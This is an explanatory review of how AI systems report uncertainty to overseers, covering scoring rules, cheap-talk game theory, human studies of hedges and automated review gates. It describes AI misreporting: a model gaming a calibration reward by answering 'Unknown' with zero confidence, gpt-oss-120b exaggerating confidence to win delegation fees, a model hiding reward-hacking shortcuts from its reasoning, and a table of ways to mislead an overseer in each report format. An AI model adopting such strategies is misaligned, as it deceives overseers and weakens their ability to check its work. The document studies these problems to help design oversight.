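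The correctness term is needed because the model chooses which answer the developers will grade. Under the Brier score alone, a model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive a perfect score. Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. With twice the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 for an honest answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. If the Brier penalty is replaced with the logarithmic one, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 65%.

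Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, under different rewards and measured its accuracy. The table shows the results on a question set like the one Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
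|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the formula. By the end of training under such rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This report is honest and perfectly calibrated because "Unknown" is never the right answer. The model earned its reward by choosing a claim for which calibration was easy, much like an agent that names the time zone as its crux.

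The formula doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, even on easy problems, where a model trained only for correctness got 53% right. Tan and colleagues also give mathematical conditions under which a reward can't make it worthwhile for a model to give up. A model trained with one reward that met these conditions still got only 33% of those easy problems right, so developers need to check accuracy as well as calibration after training, even when the reward meets the conditions.

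## When does an AI gain by misreporting, and does the format matter?

A scoring rule can reward honesty in an AI that cares only about its score. But an AI may also benefit from what the overseer does, for example because its developers trained it on how often people use its work. Suppose the agent in the release example gains from every release. Half of its changes have a 4% chance of breaking the service and half have a 30% chance. With honest reports, the overseer loses 7 per change on average. If the agent reports "4%" every time and the overseer believes it, the overseer releases everything and loses 17 per change on average.

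An overseer who knows the agent is misreporting will ignore the reports and review every change, for a loss of 10. This avoids 7 of the 10 that misreporting adds to the loss when the overseer trusts the reports. The overseer can't avoid the other 3, because the reports no longer separate the safe changes from the dangerous ones.

A smaller conflict of interest may do no harm. If the overseer's limit for releasing a change is a 10% risk and the agent would prefer 15%, they still agree about both kinds of change here, so the agent has no reason to misreport either.

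### How much can a biased system convey?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the sender and the reader want different things.

Let m be the chance that a piece of work is correct, and suppose the overseer initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The overseer picks a level of trust, y, such as the share of the usual checks to skip. The overseer's loss is (y − m)², which is smallest when y equals m. The system's loss is (y − m − b)², where the bias b is 0.05, so it does best when the overseer trusts its work slightly more than the work deserves.

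Exact honest reports can't last in this situation. If the overseer took them at face value, a system with a 60% chance of being right would report 65%. The overseer would learn to subtract 5 points, and the system would then add another 5. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the system in effect reports only which of several intervals m lies in. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the intervals for a case like this one, with the bias in the other direction:

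1. An overseer who knows only that m lies in a certain interval sets trust at its midpoint.
2. At the boundary between two intervals, the system must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred trust level there, which is the boundary plus 0.05, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.
3. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2.
4. Three intervals then have lengths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals won't fit, because the upper three alone would be longer than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

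The overseer can therefore tell at most three messages apart. The top message covers every confidence level from 47% to 100%. The overseer can't distinguish a system that is 99% sure from one that is 50% sure, because the second would copy any message that set the first apart. Low reports are more precise because a system that gains from being trusted more has less reason to send them.

| Bias | Most messages the overseer can tell apart | Typical error in the overseer's estimate |
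|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the standard deviation of m around the overseer's estimate. Without a report it would be 0.29, so a bias of 0.25 makes the reports worthless.

The format hardly matters in this model unless it has too few options. Messages get their meaning from how the system uses them, so, as Dean remarks, they could just as well be the names of football teams. With a bias of 0.05, a scale of 101 percentages conveys no more than three words would, but a two-word scale would raise the typical error to 0.15.

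The system also loses from its own bias. Its average loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting honestly, so it would benefit from training that made it honest, provided that overseers could tell it was honest.

With a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages. Another equilibrium always exists in which the system sends random messages and the overseer ignores them. Real senders may reveal more than the theory predicts, though. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), people consistently did, although they revealed less as their interests moved away from the reader's.

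### Claims that the overseer can check

The result changes if the overseer can verify what the system reports. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. (His own model covers the ground in between, where lying is possible but costly.)

Suppose an agent has a log it can't forge, showing how many of four checks its change failed. Every number from zero to four is equally likely. The agent wants to look good and can choose whether to show the log.

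1. If the overseer assumed that a missing log meant an average result, two failures, agents with zero or one would show their logs.
2. A missing log would then mean two, three or four failures, which average three, so agents with two would show theirs as well.
3. Only agents with three or four would still be silent, with an average of 3.5, so those with three would show theirs.

A sceptical overseer can therefore treat a missing log as four failures. But this works only if the overseer knows that the agent has a log. If half of all agents have none, agents whose logs show three or four failures can withhold them without being distinguishable from agents that have no log. The agents that submit no log then average only 2.4 failures.

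A conditional report can bring part of an AI's claim under these rules. When the agent in the release example says its claim depends on the library version, the overseer can run the test and see which version the server has. The overseer can't verify the agent's probabilities from a single case, but can check them over many reports. If an agent has put a 20% chance on the new version in twenty reports, about four of the tests should find it. If none does, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the estimates were accurate, the agent is probably naming risks it doesn't believe in.

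The weakness is that the overseer has to think of the right questions. An overseer who sees no mention of disk space can't tell whether the agent checked the disk and found it fine, found it nearly full, or never thought of it. The agent that may have no log poses the same problem, and an overseer who assumed the worst about every unmentioned question would have to review everything. Asking "Is there enough disk space?" forces the agent to make a claim.

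An agent can gain by leaving out the crux even when everything it reports is true. In the release example, the honest point probability is 8%, and an overseer who sees only that number releases the change every time. An overseer who sees a complete conditional report runs a library test first and then releases the change only 80% of the time. An agent that wants releases would therefore prefer the point format.

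The overseer could respond by reviewing any change whose report names no test. The agent would then do better to name the library test than to stay silent. It could do better still by naming the server's time zone, which it knows is correct, and claiming that the change can't break the service if the time zone is right. That test always passes, so the overseer always releases the change. But a single break would disprove this claim, though it wouldn't disprove a report of "8%". With a true risk of 8%, the first break would come after 12 or 13 releases on average.

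### The Confidence Game

An AI that wants future work might stay honest to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines this with a model in which a user decides, task by task, whether to delegate to an AI agent. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5 and always succeed, or pay the agent 0.1 and risk failure. She does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

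In this two-round game, the agent knows whether each task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It reports "high" or "low" and earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. She also doesn't know whether it is an able agent, for which 80% of tasks are easy, or a less able one, for which 20% are. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds. If she doesn't, she never learns whether it would have.

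Arghal and colleagues prove that neither round has an equilibrium in which every agent reports honestly. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute any failure after a "high" report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report "high", collect the fee and fail without seeming dishonest. In the last round, it also has no future fees to protect.

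How often the agent exaggerates depends on its reputation and its patience. Suppose the user delegates only after a "high" report. If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, it reports "high" on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, it still exaggerates on every hard task only when this round's fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next round's fee, because it fails on 85% of hard tasks. A more patient agent exaggerates only some of the time, but it never stops completely, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. Trust can therefore encourage exaggeration, since a trusted agent has less to lose from one failure.

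An agent can also gain by under-reporting. If a "low" report makes the user do the task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have failed. But reporting an easy task as "low" helps the agent only if the user treats "low" at least as favourably as "high". Honest agents make that difficult because they always report easy tasks as "high". Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can be part of an equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Even then, the strategic agent also reports some hard tasks as "high".

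### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the first round. They told it that it was strategic and able, gave it its true chance of success and asked it to maximise its fees. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it reported "high" on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Poor calibration can't explain the exaggeration, because the model was given its true chance of success.

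The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In situations where the only equilibrium was to report "high" on every hard task, it did so 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a "high" report. Its average estimate was 68% in cases where she was certain to delegate. A model that predicts its users' behavior more accurately might exaggerate more.

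Under-reporting was rare, at 1% to 3% of easy tasks, which is too little to test the theory's prediction about when it occurs.

The researchers also tested the model on real tasks: 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model answered each question once normally and once as part of the game, and both times stated its confidence between 0 and 1.

| | Ordinary question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
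| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a fall in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of strategic reporting, and it matters more to an overseer who uses confidence to decide which answers to check.

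The model also reported its confidence more coarsely in the game. There, 94% of its reports were multiples of 0.1 and 56% were exactly 1.0, although the prompt allowed three decimal places. Only 10% of its ordinary reports were multiples of 0.1. This pattern resembles the broad top message in Crawford and Sobel's model, but the game prompt was much longer and asked for more, so the incentive may not be the only cause.

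To measure the harm from exaggeration, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's reporting in the first game with a user whose choices they calculated. They assumed that a strategic agent always reports "high" in the second round. A user who believed the reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent misreports could recover only 29% of that loss. No reader could recover the other 71%, like the 3 in the release example. When the user correctly believed that most agents were less able, exaggeration could leave her worse off than having no agent.

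These results come from one model that was told to pursue fees, so they don't show whether deployed systems have such a motive. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could create one, since earlier studies found that such training can make models manipulative or sycophantic.

### Does any evidence compare formats?

No published experiment appears to keep an AI's incentive and tasks the same and vary only the format of its uncertainty report. The Confidence Game comes close. With similar prompts, the model exaggerated on 62% of hard tasks when it had to choose "high" or "low", and on 65% when it could state any number from 0 to 1. For the second figure, a task counts as hard if the model's ordinary confidence was below 0.6, and a report counts as "high" if it was at least 0.6. This fits the theory that a finer scale doesn't help. But the tasks changed along with the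 scale, and with another style of prompt the figures were 56% and 81%.

The researchers also varied what the model had to write besides its report. Asking it to state how likely the user was to delegate reduced exaggeration by 21 percentage points in matched situations. Across five prompts, which all asked for the same "high" or "low" report, the exaggeration rate ranged from 56%, when the model first had to work out its expected payoff from each report, to 86%. An overseer might therefore get more honest reports by asking for extra information. A company that sells an AI could also increase exaggeration by using such wording in instructions that the user never sees.

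*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models as senders in a one-round cheap-talk game where they can write any message. This is closer to how models use verbal hedges, but it doesn't show whether the same models would be more honest if they had to give a number.

### What misreporting could look like in each format

An agent that wants a release could use each format differently. Only the first row of the table has been tested directly, in the Confidence Game. The other rows follow from what each format leaves out.

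| Format | Possible misreport | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Point probability | "9%" for a risk of 12% | Exaggerated confidence tested |
| Probability range | "0% to 9%" for "0% to 40%" | Inferred |
| Verbal hedge | "Very unlikely" for a risk of 18% | Inferred |
| Second-order distribution | All the probability on 8%, when the truth is either 0% or 40% | Inferred |
| Conditional report | The time zone named as the crux, with no mention of the library | Inferred |

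Small changes to a point probability are hard to catch. An overseer would need the outcomes of roughly 400 releases to tell a 12% risk from the reported 9% with reasonable confidence. A Brier penalty wouldn't prevent such changes, because even a small gain from the release would outweigh the tiny penalty for a 3-point error.

When an agent reports a probability range, its best misreport depends on how the overseer reads the range. A cautious overseer looks at the upper end, so an agent that wants a release gains by lowering it. An agent that prefers a review, perhaps because it is blamed for breaks, could widen "2% to 6%" to "0% to 15%". No single outcome can contradict either range.

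Prediction intervals are easier to check, but an agent could still misreport while keeping its average coverage on target. It could give very wide intervals for most changes and narrow, far too optimistic ones for the few whose release would benefit it most. To catch this, an overseer would have to check coverage separately for the changes with narrow intervals.

A verbal hedge can mislead without being false. Under Directive 203, the agent can truthfully call an 18% risk "very unlikely", knowing that the overseer may take this to mean a much lower risk and release the change. The agent could also choose "doubtful" over "a chance" to draw attention away from a warning sign.

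Misreporting is hardest to detect in second-order distributions. The agent that doesn't know the library version can claim to be sure that the risk is 8%, which suggests that nothing is left to investigate. Because the average is correct, single outcomes can't expose the false certainty.

An agent may also learn to leave things out without calculating that this will help it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, separate from any production model, put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Written reasoning is not an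 uncertainty report, so this is only an analogy. But an overseer who orders a review whenever an agent names an open question puts similar pressure on what the agent mentions, and training on release rates could teach the agent to stop naming such questions.

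## How do people and automated checks act on each format?

Even an honest report is useful only if the overseer responds to it well. Extra detail never hurts an ideal reader, but in several experiments people's decisions were no better, or slightly worse, when an AI's answers came with extra information about uncertainty.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a human helper sees the target pattern and describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral". An AI worker, GPT-4.1, sees the 24 available pieces and places one of them. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who took the helper's position and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the AI about it or give a clearer instruction. Only 36.4% of the moves were right, so a careful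 helper would have rejected most of them.

Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column is calculated from the other two, and counts a decision as right if the participant accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 43% |
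| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 56% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50.2% | 60.1% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% | 68% |

With the original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the helper's words, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about a quarter, even though they contained no probability, because people could compare them with what they had asked for.

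The hedges in the third row worked almost as well as a view of the board, but no real system could produce them. Researchers who knew the right answers had placed them only on wrong moves, so a hedge meant the move was wrong. In the more realistic fourth row, the AI's messages contained a hedge whenever its stated probabilities were spread widely enough over the pieces. Participants thought this AI sounded about as unsure as the one in the third row, but they were much worse at telling its right moves from its wrong ones.

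On the moves in this study, the AI's stated confidence separated right from wrong no better than a coin flip. In a separate test, adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty, because the model tended to switch to a look-alike and remain just as confident.

Some right moves were therefore hedged, and acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a good sign. These subgroups were small. Overall, participants made slightly fewer right decisions with hedges than with a description alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. An ideal reader could have done at least as well as with the description by ignoring the hedges.

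### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues placed hedges at random in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) and found that people did better with them. They asked 404 people in the US eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. Two groups saw hedges on half of these answers, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

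| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with the AI that never hedged. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens the evidence that wording matters for accuracy. Wording did affect people's willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

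People can't use random hedges to identify wrong answers. The hedges probably helped because they made people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects held for a more accurate AI, random hedges would reduce people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

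People also infer the cause of the uncertainty from the wording. With first-person hedges, 21% of participants blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% for impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found in *More Than Confidence Scores* that different sources of uncertainty affect trust differently, so the perceived cause may matter.

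Longer answers can also raise trust even when they are no more accurate. According to Petridis and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that longer explanations increase people's confidence whether or not the answer is right. An overseer might therefore trust a conditional report more than "8%" just because it is longer. Length can't explain the effect of hedges in the puzzle study, where the versions with descriptions differed by only about two words on average.

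### A score for the answer, the step or the word

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, and a single score doesn't show which are which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether finer scores help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Every group saw the same answers with different information about uncertainty.

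| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the three displays improved accuracy, and the small declines could be due to chance. Word-level scores made people agree with the AI significantly more often, possibly because the display coloured doubtful words red, which could make the rest of the text look more reliable than it was. But a low token probability may only mean that the model could have chosen a synonym.

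People who saw scores for each step did less checking of their own. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and followed fewer links. But they were selective, searching on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right, so most of the searches they skipped were for answers that didn't need correcting. This selectivity didn't lead to more right answers, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle by searching.

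The experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail. The whole-answer and step scores came from asking the model, while the word scores came from token probabilities. The displays also differed, with a bar for the answer, a diagram for the steps and coloured text for the words. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this reflects how such scores work in practice, since each level needs its own method.

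### Telling people what to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people more help deciding where to look. Their 18 participants each verified two long answers written by the small model Qwen3-8B and could make only five checks per answer. For one answer, each sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, a system called U-Lens listed specific doubtful details in order of priority, explained the concern about each and suggested how to check it.

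Participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free statements with the labels, and 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. They accurately judged the correctness of what they checked 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant in such a small study. U-Lens seems to have helped people find errors more than it helped them judge what they found.

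Much of the benefit may have come from breaking ties. Both systems used scores from the same statistical model, but the baseline reduced them to three labels. Participants said it often marked too many sentences, which left them to choose among those sentences themselves. U-Lens kept the ranking and pointed to smaller pieces of text, so we can't tell from the study how much each feature contributed. Some participants worried about concentrating on the items the system had selected.

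Of the designs in these experiments, U-Lens is the most like a conditional report. It identifies something to investigate and how to investigate it, but it doesn't show how the result would change the overall conclusion. An overseer with five checks could use that missing information to skip a doubtful detail that doesn't affect the decision.

### Percentages, bands and dots

Experiments with plain confidence scores have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which people classified sentiment and answered questions better when they saw an AI's numerical confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that the AI's confidence was low did not help them find the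 right answer.

This matters for the release example, which assumes that a human review catches every fault. If reviewers caught only half of them, a review would still cost 10 but would prevent only half the expected loss from a break. The overseer should then order a review only when the chance of a break is above 20%, instead of 10%. So an overseer who uses a calibrated report also needs to know what share of faults reviewers catch.

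Prediction intervals can be hard to read even for people who use forecasts at work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed wards. The tool forecast how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent. One version showed only the forecast line, and another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, with a short explanation behind an information button.

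The researchers asked participants which days had the lowest or highest values, and which had the least or most uncertainty. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for missed days and wrongly named ones. With the band on the screen, participants scored 0.70 and 0.72 on questions about the values, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on questions about uncertainty, which required comparing the band's width on different days. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.0 without the band.

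Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because the forecasts were uncertain. The band also didn't significantly affect answers to questions participants could answer without it. The study therefore shows that people misread the intervals, not that the intervals led to worse staffing. But a planner who misreads which days are uncertain can't use the band to decide when to keep spare staff.

An AI system can also state a probability as a frequency, such as "8 out of 100 changes like this break the service". This gives an ideal reader the same information as "8%". Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI and made them less prone to confirmation bias. The results depended on people's age and familiarity with statistics.

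Frequencies can show a full distribution too. A quantile dot plot draws a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. In the earlier downtime example, one change has a distribution with two peaks. A 20-dot plot of it would put one dot at 1 minute, nine at 2 minutes, nine at 10 minutes and one at 11 minutes. An overseer worried about outages longer than 8 minutes could count ten dots and see that the chance is 50%. Prabhudesai and colleagues studied 17 people valuing houses and found that such plots made them slow down and think more analytically. A small qualitative study can't show that this improves decisions, but counting dots does avoid comparing widths, which the hospital staff found difficult.

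### Learning to accept or to verify

Overseers usually see many reports from the same system, and what happened after earlier reports affects how they respond to later ones. Doula and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, argue that designers should treat this as a repeated game. In each round, the AI gives a recommendation with an uncertainty signal, and the user either accepts it or makes the effort to verify it. The user sees the consequences and learns a policy, such as accepting confident recommendations and verifying doubtful ones. A user who never sees consequences may accept everything.

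In the release example, an overseer could learn a bad policy from calibrated reports. If a change has a 12% chance of breaking the service, a review is worthwhile, because it has a loss of 10 and releasing without one has an expected loss of 12. But 88% of such reviews find nothing wrong. There is a 53% chance that the first five all find nothing, and an overseer might then conclude that reviews are a waste of time.

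*The Confidence Game* describes a pilot in which Doula and colleagues gave 180 participants feedback after each item and used a scoring rule that graded the participants' own choices. Participants verified more often and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often. The pilot introduced the feedback and the scoring rule together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Other evidence suggests that feedback is important. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

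These results make it harder to compare formats in short experiments. Participants in the studies by Kim and Villavicencio saw only eight answers each. An overseer who receives hundreds of reports and sees the outcomes could learn what an unfamiliar format means in practice, or learn to ignore it.

### Thresholds and ties

The simplest automated check compares the stated risk with a threshold and sends every case above it to a human reviewer. This works well if reviewers can handle them all. When they can't, the check also has to pick out the most urgent cases, which is hard to do if many reports give the same risk.

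Suppose a gate receives 10,000 reports a day and reviewers have time for 500. 200 reports state a risk above 12%, 3,000 state exactly 12%, and 6,800 state less than 10%. If the gate selects only risks above 12%, it sends 200 cases to review and leaves 300 review slots unused. If it also includes risks of exactly 12%, it sends 3,200 cases, more than six times what the reviewers can handle. No threshold produces 500 cases, so the gate has to fill the remaining 300 slots another way, such as at random.

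Ties of this size are realistic. In the tests by Dai and Wang, each model's three most common percentages made up at least 78% of its responses, so the most common one made up at least 26%, or 2,600 reports out of 10,000. A verbal scale with seven terms also produces large ties, because at least one term must appear in 1,429 or more of the 10,000 reports. For a yes-or-no question, a 90% prediction set is even cruder. It would contain only "no break" for the 6,800 safer changes and both outcomes for the other 3,200, including the 200 riskiest.

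Perfectly calibrated reports can still hide large differences in risk. Suppose each of the 3,000 tied changes has a 20% chance of running on a server with the new library version. The chance of a break is 40% with that version and 5% otherwise, or 12% overall. About 360 of the 3,000 changes would break the service, and reviewing 300 at random would catch about 36 of them.

A conditional report could break the tie. If every tied report listed the library version as the deciding factor, the gate could run library tests until it found 300 changes on servers with the new version. This would take about 1,500 tests and cost 3,000 in total. Reviewing those 300 changes would catch 120 faults instead of 36. The 84 additional faults would have caused a loss of 8,400, so the overseer would save 5,400 after paying for the tests.

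### When is the right order enough?

If reviewers can check a fixed number of changes and there are no ties, the gate works as long as the stated risks rank the changes correctly. An agent that doubled every risk it stated would be badly calibrated, but the same 500 changes would still rank highest and go to review.

Calibration matters when the gate compares a risk with a cost. An agent that doubled its figures would report 16% for a change with an 8% risk, and a gate with a 10% cut-off would send that change to an unnecessary review. If several agents shared a queue, the change would also go ahead of a riskier one that another agent correctly reported at 12%, even if each agent ranked its own changes perfectly. An organisation also needs calibrated figures to estimate how many faults it will miss and to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

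In the puzzle study, two signals ranked cases about equally well but differed greatly in calibration. For 554 moves by GPT-4.1, Poelitz and colleagues compared the token probability of the chosen piece with the probability the model gave when they asked for one separately.

| | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 97% | 55% |
| Share of moves that were right | 53% | 53% |
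| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.644 | 0.648 |

A gate that reviewed a fixed number of the least confident moves would do about equally well with either signal. The choice of signal would matter more for a gate that reviewed every move with confidence below 90%. The token probabilities average 97%, so at most 27% of the moves could fall below that threshold, although 47% of the moves were wrong.

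Correcting the calibration didn't improve the ranking. When Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities, the average calibration gap fell to 0.16, but AUROC was 0.62. With either of the original signals, a wrong move would rank as more confident than a right one about a third of the time, so even the better-calibrated signal would be a weak basis for choosing which moves to review.

### Models that read other systems' hedges

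A program can compare "8%" with a threshold directly, but it needs a way to interpret "this probably won't break anything". Developers can use another language model for that. The model should estimate how sure the writer was, regardless of how likely the claim is to be true.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this separation on ten models that are now old, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that…" and estimated the probability the speaker would assign to the statement. Some statements were impossible to judge, such as one about how many pets her boss has. Others were well-known facts or simple falsehoods.

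When the statements were impossible to judge, seven of the ten models matched typical human answers better than individual people did on average. When the models could judge the statements themselves, they did worse. The six best models gave probabilities averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers used the same hedges. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap depended heavily on the phrase, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed significant gaps of 6 to 17 points.

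A 7-point gap could change the decision in the release example. Suppose an agent writes a hedge that means 12%, and the checking model interprets it as 8.5% when it expects the change to be safe and as 15.5% when it doesn't. The model would release the change in the first case and order a review in the second.

A checker may have good reason to disagree with the agent, and a gate could sensibly combine their opinions, but it should do so in a step separate from interpreting the agent's hedge. If the checker's opinion has already affected its reading of the hedge, combining the two counts that opinion twice. The problem would be worst when the checker and the agent run on the same model and share a false belief, because the checker would read the hedge as more reassuring than the agent meant it.

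In a related study, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 open models with false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. They measured whether each model accepted the claim. Models were less likely to accept weakly worded claims ("might be") and reports of someone's belief ("my brother believes"). This suggests that they give hedged claims less weight, as a good reader should.

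But some features unrelated to certainty were also especially persuasive, including commands such as "Remember that…", a formal tone and language for children. An agent could therefore influence a checking model by changing its tone without changing the uncertainty it reports. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally harder to persuade. The largest model tested had about 30 billion parameters, and the claims came from users instead of other AI systems, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. The test also measured whether a model accepted a claim, not what probability it attached to the wording, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have the bias that Belem and colleagues found.

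*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested models that grade answers and found that all of them, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, instead of grading only on correctness. If developers used such a model's grades in training, they would reward an agent for leaving out honest hedges.

A system can avoid much of this by passing probabilities as numbers in fixed fields. For a conditional report, the fields would include the test's name and the chance of a break given each result, and ordinary software could do the arithmetic. The agent can still misreport or be wrong, but the gate no longer depends on how another model interprets "probably".

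### Deferring on more than one score

A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how well the human reviewer would do. Suppose the reviewer has time for only one of two cases. In the first, the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 28% chance. In the second, the chances are 12% and 2%. A confidence threshold would send the reviewer the first case, which reduces the chance of an error by only 2 points, when sending the second would reduce it by 10.

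Systems that learn to defer try to estimate which cases a person would handle better than they would. They need examples of human decisions, which are often scarce, and they can fail when new cases differ from the training data. In fraud detection, for example, criminals may adopt a method that appears in neither the system's training data nor its records of past reviews. The learned rule for deferring could then be wrong in the cases where people are most needed.

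*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson et al., 2026) proposes switching between deferral rules instead of relying on one. Its two methods choose the rule by estimating epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from missing knowledge. They also account for some errors being worse than others, limited data on human decisions, and limits on how many cases people can handle. In tests on fraud detection, both methods performed better than existing ones and were better calibrated.

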